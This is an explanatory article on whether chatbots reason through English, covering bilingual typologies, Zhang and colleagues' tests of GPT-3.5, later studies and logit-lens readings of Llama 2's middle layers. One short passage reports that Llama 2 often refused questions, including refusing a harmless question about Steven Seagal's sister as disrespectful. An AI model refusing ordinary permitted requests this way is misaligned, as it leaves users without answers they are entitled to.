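# English-Centric Reasoning and Subordinate Multilingualism in Chatbots

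## What it means for a chatbot to work through English

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text. Several well-known models learn mostly from English text but answer questions in many other languages. When such a model answers a Chinese question in Chinese, it might do the work in Chinese, in English, or in some form that belongs to no language. In *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) call working through English subordinate multilingualism. The term comes from the study of bilingual people and describes a speaker who handles other languages by translating into a dominant one, working there and translating back.

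Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in Chinese, for a famous brand of baseball bat, but uses the word for the flying animal. English uses "bat" for both the animal and the sports equipment, while Chinese has separate words, 蝙蝠 (*biānfú*) for the animal and 球拍 (*qiúpāi*) for the equipment. The question makes no sense to a Chinese reader if it uses *biānfú*. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT both versions, and the choice of word seemed to make no difference to the reply.

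A model could arrive at the same brand name by several routes, and the user would not see which one it took. It could translate the question into English, where both Chinese words become "bat" and the mistake disappears, find the answer there and translate it back into Chinese. Zhang and colleagues inferred this route. But a model could also give the brand name without translating anything. If it learned its internal representations of the animal and the equipment mostly from English text, where both are spelled the same way, they might be so similar that the wrong Chinese word leads to the same answer as the right one. Or the model might be weak in Chinese, barely understand *biānfú*, and rely on the easier words around it, since "baseball" and "brand" are enough to suggest an answer. Even a model that worked well entirely in Chinese might treat the word as a slip and answer the question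 the user probably meant.

### Compound, coordinate and subordinate bilinguals

Linguists have long sorted bilingual people into three types, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with the English and French words for a knife. For a compound bilingual, "knife" and "couteau" are two labels for one concept. Compound bilinguals mostly grow up with both languages from birth and switch between them easily. A coordinate bilingual keeps a separate representation for each language, so "knife" and "couteau" may call up somewhat different things, and the same task may have different results depending on the language. A subordinate bilingual whose dominant language is English connects "couteau" to the concept only through the word "knife".

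Among chatbots, a compound model would have one store of concepts that all its languages share equally, and should do equally well in each. A coordinate model would have a separate store of concepts or knowledge for each language, so it might answer a question correctly in French but not in English. A subordinate model would do everything in English and lose a little meaning in each translation.

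The National Academies chapter *Bilingualism and Second-Language Learning* traces the typology to the linguist Uriel Weinreich, who in 1953 classified bilinguals by how the words of their languages relate to concepts. The subordinate bilingual that Zhang and colleagues describe translates a whole task into the dominant language, formulates an answer there and translates it back. The difference matters for chatbots because relying on a dominant language for the meanings of words doesn't entail translating whole tasks into it. A learner may need "knife" to understand "couteau" and still never compose an English sentence before producing a French one.

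In 1954 the psychologists Susan Ervin and Charles Osgood worked with two types of bilingualism, compound and coordinate. The linguist Karl Diller pointed out in *"Compound" and "Coordinate" Bilingualism* (1970) that their compound type covered two rather different people. One is a pupil who learns French from vocabulary lists, understanding each French word through its English equivalent. The other is a child of a Swedish-speaking mother and a Finnish-speaking father, who has used both languages since infancy and relies on neither as the base. Weinreich's scheme would class the pupil as subordinate and the child as compound. In the older literature, "compound" can therefore mean nearly the opposite of what it means in current work on language models.

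Diller thought the distinction between compound and coordinate bilinguals was empty, partly because experts contradicted one another. The psychologist Wallace Lambert came to count everyone who learned a second language outside the home after the age of ten as coordinate, which would include many of the pupils Ervin and Osgood called compound. The experiments didn't help either. Lambert had asked bilinguals to rate words such as "house" and "maison" on scales such as hot to cold or beautiful to ugly, expecting compound bilinguals to rate the pair alike and coordinate bilinguals to rate it differently. But only the coordinate bilinguals who had learned their languages in different places, say French in Paris and English in Montreal, gave different ratings. Those who had learned both in Montreal answered like compound bilinguals. Diller thought the ratings reflected people's experience of houses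 and had little to do with how they stored words.

Psychologists eventually stopped looking for behaviour that would tell the types apart. The National Academies chapter attributes this to the difficulty of making the distinction measurable, and adds that research on types of bilingual people has generally not found consistent differences in how they perform tasks. Anyone who wants to classify a chatbot by its answers faces the same problem.

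A distinction between words and concepts replaced the typology. *Understanding bilingual memory* (French and Jacquet, 2004) describes broad agreement that a bilingual's two languages share one level of concepts. The main support comes from priming experiments, in which seeing a word in one language speeds up recognition of a related word in the other. Researchers are less sure whether the word forms are stored separately. Seeing "chien" in a list does not make a French-English bilingual faster at recognising "dog" later, and some researchers took this as a sign of two stores. French and Jacquet object that dissimilar synonyms within one language also fail to speed each other up, though nobody concludes that those synonyms belong to separate vocabularies.

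In this newer picture, going through the first language is a stage of learning. According to the Revised Hierarchical Model, which *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* summarises, a beginner's links from second-language words to concepts are very weak, so a new word first activates its translation and reaches its meaning from there. As proficiency grows, the direct links strengthen and the learner depends less on translation. One competing model, BIA+, puts both languages in a single integrated vocabulary, as *The effect of representational preference on second language lexical access* explains, and Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) asked in a title whether it was time to leave the Revised Hierarchical Model behind. The competing theories still agree on the two points that bear most on chatbots, which *The Role of Language Proficiency in False Memory* lists.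 Both languages draw on a shared system of concepts, and the links from words to concepts are stronger in the first language. A speaker can therefore be slower and less accurate in a second language even without translating.

French also built a small neural network to predict the next word in a stream of three-word sentences, which alternated between stretches of English (such as "boy lifts toy") and stretches of French (such as "femme soulève stylo"). Each language had twelve words, and nothing marked where a sentence ended or where the language changed. After 20,000 sentences, the network's internal representations were grouped by language and, within each language, by part of speech. But French and Jacquet note that the patterns of activity for the two languages still overlapped heavily. One network's representations of two languages can therefore be both separate and shared, depending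 on how closely one looks. Because the network had no access to meaning, it cannot show whether concepts would merge across languages.

### From tokens to word probabilities

Today's chatbots also work by predicting what comes next, on a much larger scale. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, is a convenient example because anyone can inspect its internal workings. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes how it computes its predictions.

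The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 of them. A token can belong to several languages, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest version of Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest version and 80 in the largest. At each layer the model computes an adjustment to a token's vector, based on that vector and the vectors of all the tokens before it, and adds the adjustment on. For the token at position *i* and layer *j*,

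$$v_{i,j} = v_{i,j-1} + a_{i,j}$$

where $v_{i,j}$ is the token's hidden state after layer *j* and $a_{i,j}$ is the adjustment that the layer adds. The hidden state keeps the same length from the first layer to the last, but its contents change. Early on it mostly reflects the token itself. By the end it has to serve for predicting the next token.

The output step makes that prediction. The model multiplies the last hidden state by a large matrix, which gives every token *t* in the vocabulary a score $z_t$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

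$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

This procedure does not require an English sentence between a Chinese question and the first token of a Chinese answer. Every layer contains only vectors, and calling a vector English, Chinese, or neither is an inference. Because hidden states have the same length at every layer, researchers can apply the output step to a middle layer and see which words come out, a technique called the logit lens, but the result is still an interpretation of the vector. Actual English text can enter this process only if it is in the prompt or the model writes it, since every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow.

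### Three meanings of "reasoning in English"

Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 Estonian news story in which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". People who say this may mean any of three things.

People who say a chatbot works through English may mean that its behaviour looks translated. A Chinese letter may contain phrases that only an English speaker would use, or a model may give the same answer to two questions that differ in Chinese but coincide in English, as with "bat". The evidence is the text the user sees, which is easy to collect but hard to trace to a cause. A model could have learned English-sounding Chinese from web pages that people had translated from English, in which case the translation happened long before the user asked the question. Similarly, Diller gives the example of French speakers who say "Yesterday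 I have eaten lunch", following the French past tense. The sentence shows the influence of French grammar, but not that the speaker composed a French sentence first.

People who say a chatbot works through English may instead mean that its hidden states lie closer to English than to other languages. Hidden states are vectors inside the model, so researchers can test this claim only on models whose internals they can access. Wendler and colleagues found such a bias in Llama 2. They interpret the middle layers as working with concepts that are biased towards English because the model saw so much of it in training. This differs from producing an answer in English and then translating it. The bias may not show in the answer, because the last layers may still turn the concepts into idiomatic Chinese.

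Or they may mean the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model receives a question in Chinese, writes three paragraphs of English and then answers in Chinese, it has worked through English in the plainest sense, and readers of English can check this. But the model may have written those paragraphs in English only because of an instruction or a pattern learned in training, so their language is weak evidence about the hidden states behind each word. A model could write its reasoning in Chinese while the hidden states in its middle layers are closer to English at every token.

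Researchers often get better results when they have a model translate a question into English first, and this practice can also be confused with the model using English internally. Wendler and colleagues distinguish this explicit use of English as a pivot language, an intermediate language between two others, from an implicit pivot inside the model. The gain from explicit translation shows that the model is better at the task in English, but it is weak evidence that the model was already translating internally. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since a model that already translated every question well would gain little from doing so explicitly.

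### How much of the training text is English

Whichever of these a researcher has in mind, the suspicion that English is involved starts with the training data. Llama 2's published figures show that its training text is 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese, or about 690 tokens of English for every token of Chinese. Because the full collection contains two trillion tokens, even the small shares are large amounts of text. Wendler and colleagues calculate that they come to 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.6 billion of Chinese.

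OpenAI reported that about 7% of the training text for GPT-3, by word count, was in languages other than English. GPT-3 was released in 2020 and is the predecessor of GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. This figure is not strictly comparable with the Llama 2 shares, which count tokens, because a tokenizer built mainly for English splits many other languages into more tokens per word. The figures for both models are also old, and one model's share does not carry over to its successors.

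A chatbot can handle a language well even if that language makes up a small share of its training data. Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?*, compared ChatGPT with the best systems from a 2022 translation competition. Those systems learn from many matched sentence pairs, whereas GPT models learn mainly from text in one language at a time, with a strong bias towards English. From Chinese into English, ChatGPT scored 81.2 on an automatic measure of translation quality, against 81.0 for the best competitor. From English into Chinese, it scored 84.4 against 86.7. ChatGPT therefore translated well enough that it could answer Chinese questions by working through English, but these scores do not show whether it did so. If it did, it trailed the specialised systems in the last step, translating the English answer into Chinese.

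## The 2023 test of GPT-3.5

Zhang and colleagues presented their study in December 2023 at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. They wanted to know which type of bilingual ChatGPT resembles. OpenAI has never released GPT-3.5's weights, so they could study only its answers and needed tasks on which compound, coordinate and subordinate models would answer differently.

The researchers first sorted tasks by how much the language matters. It should matter least for reasoning, which includes mathematics, programming and common sense. Predicting which way a dropped apple will move, for example, requires some understanding of gravity but hardly any English. Language matters somewhat more for what they call knowledge access, such as naming the city on the Thames, because a model may have learned a fact in one language and have trouble retrieving it in another. It matters most for articulation,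 such as writing a cover letter, where Japanese conventions differ from English ones.

### Tasks that survive translation

The test also depends on whether the correct answer to a task survives translation. Let $x$ be a question, $f(x)$ its correct answer, and $g$ the translation of a text into another language. Zhang and colleagues call a task translation-equivariant if, for every question $x$,

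$$g(f(x)) = f(g(x))$$

The left side means solving the task and then translating the answer, while the right side means translating the question and then solving it in the new language.

For example, the answer to "What day is it after Monday?" is "Tuesday", which is 周二 in Chinese. Translating the question into Chinese first gives 周一后是周几？, and the answer to that is also 周二.

The sentence "A bicycle can't stand on its own since it's two-tired" contains a pun in English because "two-tired" sounds like "too tired", so the left side of the equation is the Spanish word for yes. The Spanish translation says only that the bicycle has two tyres ("tiene dos llantas"), and nothing in it sounds like being tired, so the correct answer to the Spanish question is no. Because the two sides differ, spotting puns is a translation-variant task.

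The equation is about correct answers, whichever model gives them, but it also explains how a model's output might reveal that it translates. Suppose a model receives the Spanish question $g(x)$, translates it into English, solves it and translates the answer back. If its translation recovers the original English, its output is $g(f(x))$, the left side of the equation, while the correct answer is $f(g(x))$, the right side. On the weekday question the two sides are the same, so the output doesn't show whether the model translated. On the bicycle question they differ, because the model would identify a pun that the Spanish question doesn't contain.

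### From answers to a type

Zhang and colleagues collected two kinds of evidence. In what they call prompt translation, they had ChatGPT translate English questions into other languages, then asked it each version in a new session. A model that solves a translation-equivariant task independently of language should give the same answer in every language, even when that answer is wrong.

For response back-translation, they then asked ChatGPT to explain its answer, had it translate the explanation into English, and compared the result with the explanation from the English session. One question was where in an office you might find a chair, and the options were a stadium, a kitchen, a porch, a cubicle and a living room. ChatGPT chose the cubicle in both English and Chinese. In English, it explained that a cubicle is a small workspace where people sit at desks for long periods. In Chinese, it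 explained that offices usually have cubicles for employees to work in, with chairs to go with the desks.

To measure how similar two explanations were, they used BERT, an older language model from Google that can turn a text into a vector. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Zhang and colleagues took a high value as a sign that the model had reasoned the same way in both languages.

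The study combined the evidence in a flowchart that starts with translation-equivariant tasks. On these tasks, a compound model's answers and explanations should not depend on the language. If they do, the model is coordinate or subordinate, and its results on translation-variant tasks show which. A coordinate model should produce different results in different languages, while a subordinate model should produce much the same result in every language, even where a native speaker would respond differently.

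The flowchart has no category for a model that is just worse at Chinese. Such a model could have shared concepts but weaker links to them from Chinese, as bilingual people do in current psychological theories. It would make more mistakes in Chinese and fail the test for compound multilingualism. The flowchart would then classify it as coordinate or subordinate, even though it had a single store of concepts and translated nothing. Zhang and colleagues also set no threshold for how similar two explanations must be to count as the same reasoning.

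### Accuracy in six languages

For the translation-equivariant tasks, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew 50 questions from each of three collections. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five options each. WebQuestions contains factual questions, which they turned into multiple choice by adding four random cities or celebrities as wrong options. They asked every question five times in each of six languages, for a total of 4,500 answers, and used the most frequent answer in each language as the final one. The ChatGPT website's prompt limits kept them from using more questions.

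The accuracies were as follows.

| Task | English | French | German | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Common sense | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Knowledge | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

ChatGPT scored highest in English on all three tasks, tied with French on knowledge. On average, the other five languages were 10 points behind English in mathematics and 15 points behind in common sense. On knowledge, the other European languages scored about as well as English, but Japanese was 16 points behind and Chinese 28. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5's multilingualism is not compound.

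Senyu Li, who ran the experiments, gives an example of these failures in a master's thesis, *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Modal Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). ChatGPT had to work out how many geckos Brandon sold over two years if he sold 86 last year and twice as many the year before. It correctly answered 258 in English but answered 129 in French. Since 129 is 86 plus half of 86, the model probably reversed the meaning of "twice as many" and then added correctly. It could have made this mistake while translating the question into English or by misunderstanding the French directly, since both would produce 129.

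### How much fifty questions can show

With only 50 questions per task, some of these gaps could be luck. If two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ each come from $n$ separate questions, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For common sense in English and Chinese, the gap divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{0.68 - 0.52}{\sqrt{(0.68 \times 0.32 + 0.52 \times 0.48)/50}} = \frac{0.16}{0.097} \approx 1.7$$

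Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance. The gap between English and Chinese in mathematics also comes to 1.7. For knowledge, the same sum gives

$$\frac{0.96 - 0.68}{\sqrt{(0.96 \times 0.04 + 0.68 \times 0.32)/50}} = \frac{0.28}{0.072} \approx 3.9$$

which would almost never happen by chance. The Japanese knowledge gap is in between, at 2.5.

These sums treat the English and Chinese questions as separate samples, but ChatGPT answered the same 50 questions in both languages, so a paired test is more appropriate. It compares the number of questions ChatGPT got right only in English with the number it got right only in Chinese. On the common-sense questions, ChatGPT got 34 right in English and 26 in Chinese, a difference of eight. If it got eight right only in English and none only in Chinese, the difference is $8/\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8 standard errors. If it got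 24 right only in English and 16 only in Chinese, the difference is $8/\sqrt{40}$, or 1.3 standard errors. The published accuracies are compatible with both. The possible range is narrower for the knowledge questions, because ChatGPT missed only two in English. At most two can be right only in Chinese, so the 14-question difference is at least $14/\sqrt{18}$, or 3.3 standard errors.

All five other languages scored below English in common sense, but the five comparisons are not independent because they share one English score. If ChatGPT got a few of the English questions right by chance, all five gaps are too wide. English was probably ahead in common sense and mathematics, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

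The large Chinese gap in knowledge may partly reflect poor translation, because ChatGPT translated the test questions itself and a bad translation can make a question unanswerable. Zhang and colleagues compared all 50 Chinese mathematics questions with the English originals and found no errors, but they don't report the same check for the knowledge questions. These contain many names, which Chinese usually writes by sound. For example, the answer option Caleb Lane became 凯莱布-莱恩. If ChatGPT chose an unusual spelling for a famous person's name, it might then fail to identify that person when answering the question. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the script explains why ChatGPT did so much better in French, German and Spanish than in Japanese and Chinese.

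Li admits that cost kept the team from fully verifying the translations, and suggests repeating the experiments with other translators such as Google Translate. The team also could not control the temperature, which sets how random the answers are. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues object in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) that the analysis relies heavily on data generated by the tested model.

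Even if the gap is real, it is poor evidence that GPT-3.5 translated the questions into English. Suppose it did. Suppose also that it answered as well as in English whenever its translation was good, and picked one of the five options at random whenever it was bad. If $q$ is the share of good translations, then

$$0.96q + 0.20(1-q) = 0.68$$

which gives $q \approx 0.63$. The model would have had to spoil more than a third of the questions. This is hard to believe of a chatbot that translated from Chinese into English about as well as the best specialised systems of 2022, especially since it had written the Chinese versions from English in the first place. Names may be an exception. But a model that had trouble with Chinese names would also score badly if it worked entirely in Chinese.

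### Similar explanations

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's explanations across languages to measure more than whether its answers were right. On common-sense questions, the German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese explanations had an average similarity of 0.868 to the English ones and 0.849 to the French ones. They took this as further evidence that GPT-3.5 depends on English.

The result looks different if one compares English with German instead of French. In the published scores, the Chinese explanations are closer to the German ones (0.872) than to the English ones (0.863), as are the Japanese explanations (0.850 against 0.839). Averaged over the other four languages, the similarity is 0.862 to German and 0.865 to English, although nobody thinks that GPT-3.5 reasons in German. In mathematics, the Chinese explanations were closer to the French and Spanish ones (0.912 each) than to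 the English ones (0.905).

The comparison may be slightly unfair to English. ChatGPT wrote the English explanations directly but translated all the others, and its translation style may have made those more alike. The scores could therefore hide a lean towards English, but they are too close together to demonstrate one.

A more basic problem is that a model's explanation of its answer is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced it. When a user asks ChatGPT why it chose the cubicle, it writes new text that fits the question and the answer. Zhang and colleagues assume that such explanations partly reveal the model's internal reasoning, but they don't test this. The two explanations about the cubicle are similar mainly because there is only one sensible thing to say about chairs and offices. Office workers in Beijing and Boston would give much the same explanation without needing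 to translate.

### Puns

For the puns, Zhang and colleagues used sentences in English, French and Spanish, half of which contained a pun. ChatGPT identified sentences as puns so often that its accuracy was between 49% and 55% in every version, about the level of chance. They therefore looked at whether it could find the word that carries the pun, such as "atmosphere" in "Astronauts work in a nice atmosphere", and extracted its choices from its explanations by hand.

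ChatGPT found the right word in 96.5% of the original English puns. Accuracy fell to 64.6% when the puns were translated into French, 60.7% in Spanish and 51.1% in Chinese. It changed less in the other direction, falling from 88.6% to 81.3% for French puns translated into English and rising from 69.7% to 71.4% for Spanish ones.

A drop after translation is not surprising, since translation usually destroys the pun. It is stranger that ChatGPT still picked the "right" word in half of the Chinese sentences. Some of these answers may have been guesses. The pun comes at the end of both the astronaut and the bicycle sentence, so a model that tended to pick the last word would often be right without detecting any pun.

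Guesswork can't explain ChatGPT's answer about the bicycle, however. The Chinese version says only that a bicycle can't stand by itself because it has two tyres. ChatGPT replied in Chinese that the sentence contained a pun, and explained that the Chinese for "two tyres" sounds like "too tired" in English. A Chinese reader who knew no English could not have come up with this. It is probably the clearest trace of English in the study, and it is the mistake that the equation predicts for a translating model. But the joke is old, and the model may have seen it many times in English. Recognising it in Chinese requires a connection between the two languages, but the model needn't translate every question to do this. Zhang and colleagues also give French and Spanish versions, but these prove little because the translations kept the word for "tired" ("fatigué" and "cansadas"), so ChatGPT had something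 to explain without using English.

### Cover letters

The cover letters are the best evidence that GPT-3.5's Chinese looked translated. Zhang and colleagues made up applicants with random backgrounds, chose a well-known company for each, and asked ChatGPT to write the letters. A formal Chinese letter should end with 此致敬礼, a fixed expression of respect. Only two of the 250 Chinese letters (0.8%) did. The others mostly ended with literal versions of "Sincerely" (54.0%) or "Regards" (38.4%). One letter described the applicant as a 狂热的户外运动爱好者, an "avid outdoor enthusiast", which is a cliché in English job applications and very unnatural in Chinese.

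The sign-offs are strong evidence of English influence, but a model that had learned from translated templates would use them too.

Zhang and colleagues also used BERT to measure the similarity between whole letters. ChatGPT's English letters had similarity scores with its letters in other languages ranging from 0.818 for Japanese to 0.865 for German. As a baseline, they compared ChatGPT's English letters with those from Anthropic's Claude and Claude Instant, which gave scores of 0.618 and 0.643. ChatGPT's English letters were therefore more similar to its letters in other languages than to the other models' English letters. However, ChatGPT had translated its non-English letters into English before the comparison, so both texts were in its own style. A better baseline would have been two English letters by ChatGPT for the same applicant, to show how much it repeats itself within one language.

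The published letters suggest that ChatGPT repeats itself a lot. The English prompt gives the applicant's hobby as "sapping", which ChatGPT turned into hiking on serene trails. The Chinese prompt is supposed to be the same but gives the hobby as software development, yet the Chinese letter praises hiking, camping and rock climbing. Neither prompt mentions the outdoors, so the outdoor hobbies can't have come from translating the prompt. ChatGPT seems to have had a stock idea of applicants' hobbies and used it in both languages.

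### The bat and the tiger

Zhang and colleagues call the baseball-bat question strong evidence of subordinate bilingualism. ChatGPT gave the same kind of reply whether they used 蝙蝠 (the animal) or 球拍 (the equipment). When they used 老虎 ("tiger") instead, it correctly replied that the question made no sense.

The tiger comparison makes the example much stronger. A model with weak Chinese might have ignored the noun and answered from "baseball" and "brand" alone, but then it should have named a brand for the tiger too. ChatGPT did not, so the noun must have affected its answer. Translation into English would explain the whole pattern, because 蝙蝠 and 球拍 both become "bat" while 老虎 becomes "tiger".

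The tiger result does not rule out two other explanations. English text may have made the model's representations of the two kinds of bat similar, or the model may have corrected the user. Writing 蝙蝠 (the animal) for a baseball bat is a typical mistake of language learners and bad translation software, whereas nobody writes "tiger" by mistake. Even the supposedly correct version uses 球拍, which normally means a racket or paddle, instead of 球棒, the usual word for a baseball bat. If ChatGPT understood 球拍 as a baseball bat, it was already interpreting the user's wording charitably.

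It is also a single example. A fuller test would use many pairs of words that English merges into one, and compare them with pairs that only some other language merges. French has one word, "avocat", for both a lawyer and an avocado. If a chatbot let Chinese users confuse the two kinds of bat but corrected them when they confused lawyers with avocados, generosity alone would not explain the difference, and the influence would have to come from English. Telling whether the model was translating or using representations shaped by English would still require looking inside it.

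### What Zhang and colleagues concluded

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's multilingualism as a mixture of coordinate and subordinate types. In their conclusion, they mention only subordinate multilingualism, with English as the model's "native language". They cite no particular result as evidence for the coordinate part, and in their discussion they only speculate that training on separate texts in each language produces a little of it. "Mixture" is the safer description, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since some mixture would fit almost any set of answers.

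The researchers tried to repeat the experiments on Llama 2, but it often refused to answer or produced text without meaningful content, and it usually replied in English to questions in other languages. When they asked in Chinese for the name of the actor Steven Seagal's sister, it refused in English on the grounds that the question was disrespectful to Stephen Hawking's sister. The published results therefore cover only GPT-3.5.

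### The same types in later models

Nikolova Stoupak, Lejeune and Schaeffer-Lacroix (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Adapt Itself to the Language Used and the Audience*, asked whether newer versions of ChatGPT are still subordinate. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, in English and six other languages, for things like a joke, a short poem about autumn, or an email to a dentist. They judged whether each answer differed from the English one in a way that suited speakers of the language. This was true of 26.19% of GPT-3.5's answers and 80.95% of GPT-4.5's.

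Nikolova Stoupak and colleagues interpret this as a move from subordinate to coordinate multilingualism. The percentages correspond to 11 and 34 answers out of 42, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They acknowledge, however, that the judgements were partly subjective. Some of the older answers do look translated. In one Japanese joke by GPT-3.5, a tomato wins a race "because it was a sauce", which makes sense only through the English pun on "ketchup" and "catch up".

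The move to coordinate multilingualism is harder to establish. All of GPT-4.5's answers passed for textual quality because they contained so few language errors, and Nikolova Stoupak and colleagues take this as a sign that no translation was involved. But a good translation would also be free of errors. Different answers in different languages do not require separate stores of knowledge either. When asked in Japanese whether it is hard to work for a Japanese company, GPT-4.5 left out the language barrier, which it had mentioned in English. A model that did all its work in English could do the same if it took into account that the person asking spoke Japanese. The study shows that ChatGPT became much better at writing for its readers, which is compatible with any of the three types.

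Moskvina and colleagues more directly challenge the idea that everything passes through English. They tested how well three chatbots understand short scenarios in 12 languages, using an English benchmark they adapted to the other 11. GPT-4o answered 82% of the questions correctly in English, but 94% in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 89% in Chinese. If it had translated the Catalan questions into English and answered them in English, it should have done no better than on the English questions, and probably a little worse. People scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so the English questions were not noticeably harder. On this task, at least, GPT-4o does not behave like a subordinate model. However, it is a later model than GPT-3.5 and may have learned from a different mix of languages.

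Other researchers have looked for the three types inside models whose hidden states they can read. Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, fed the same 1,000 sentences in 21 languages to several open models, including BLOOM and mGPT, which generate text in the same way as GPT-3.5. In both BLOOM and mGPT, the hidden states separated increasingly by language towards the last layers, which Basirat counts as coordinate. There was little sign of other languages moving towards English in the middle layers, where one would expect to see this in a subordinate model. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, estimated how often a hidden state from one language falls into the region typical of another. In the middle layers of the same two models, about 10% of tokens from other languages fell into the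 English region, roughly the same share as fell into the French or Arabic region.

Basirat sees a clear contradiction with the claim that language models are subordinate, but it is weaker than it sounds because the two studies define the types differently. Separate groups of hidden states show that a model represents which language it is processing, but not that it stores its knowledge separately for each language. The small network trained on English and French sentences, for example, had representations that were both separate and heavily overlapping. The models also had different training data. English makes up about 30% of BLOOM's training text and about 93% of GPT-3's, and a model trained on so much more English is more likely to rely on it. Basirat accepts that the results for ChatGPT can't be checked in the same way, because nobody outside OpenAI can read its hidden states.

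## What the middle layers show when read as words

Researchers can follow a prompt through Llama 2 layer by layer, which they can't do with GPT-3.5. Wendler and colleagues did this to find out whether Llama 2 passes through English when translating from, say, French to Chinese. They mainly used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state into words.

### The logit lens

Researchers call the matrix in a model's output step the unembedding matrix, $U$. It has one row $u_t$ for each token *t*, and the token's score is the dot product of that row with the hidden state. The logit lens applies this matrix, followed by the usual conversion into probabilities (softmax), to the hidden state from an earlier layer *j*:

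$$P_j(t) = \operatorname{softmax}(U v_{i,j})_t = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot v_{i,j}}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot v_{i,j}}}$$

A researcher runs the model on a prompt, saves the last token's hidden state after each layer, and applies the formula to each state. For the largest Llama 2, this gives 80 lists of likely next words.

Each layer adds an adjustment to the hidden state, so the state after the last layer *m* is

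$$v_{i,m} = v_{i,j} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} a_{i,k}$$

As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens sets the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero. The words it gives at layer 50 are therefore the ones the model would predict if the later layers did nothing. The model does not output these intermediate predictions, and its later layers work with the whole vector rather than the words.

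### From "fleur" to 花

In one prompt, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and 雪 (snow). The prompt ended with "fleur", the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be 花 (flower). The prompt contained no English, but in the smallest Llama 2, the lens gave "flower" in the middle layers and 花 only in the last layers.

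To repeat this with many words, the researchers needed words whose language was unmistakable. They found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. At each layer, they compared the probability of the Chinese word, such as 花, with that of its translation, "flower". German, French and Russian words often consist of several tokens, so for these languages they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. They left out words that begin like their English translation, such as the French "photographier".

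The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, went through three phases when it translated into Chinese.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Version of the word that leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the vocabulary:

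$$H = -\sum_t P_j(t) \log_2 P_j(t)$$

If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 15 bits. In the first half of the layers it is 14 bits, so the lens shows no clear word in any language. Wendler and colleagues think these layers join tokens into words and words into larger units, which the lens cannot show. In the middle of the model, the entropy drops to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens. There the English word is more likely than the Chinese word, which overtakes it only in the last ten layers.

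The same pattern appeared when Llama 2 had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. It even appeared when the model only had to repeat a word in Russian, German or French. The probability of the English version still rose first, although copying a word doesn't require English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the examples before it can recognise that the task is copying, and that this understanding takes a form closer to English. If the model were translating, it would be translating the word into English and back just to copy it.

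Chinese was an exception, because the Chinese word rose together with the English one in the copying task. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The English lead may therefore depend partly on how the tokenizer splits words.

Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family, behaved like Llama 2. The smallest Llama 2 also showed the English phase when translating into Estonian, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. Its success rate on the Estonian gap-filling task was 0%, which shows that it is weak in Estonian regardless of what its middle layers contain.

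### Concepts that lie closer to English

Although "flower" appears between "fleur" and 花, Wendler and colleagues did not think the model was translating through English, because the lens reads only part of the hidden state. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state, so any part of the hidden state at right angles to all the token vectors has no effect on the words the lens shows, though later layers can still use it.

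They measured how much of a hidden state the lens can read with a quantity they call token energy:

$$E(v)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_t, v) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

A token energy of 100% means the hidden state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token's own vector. In the largest Llama 2 model, token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% just as Chinese replaced English.

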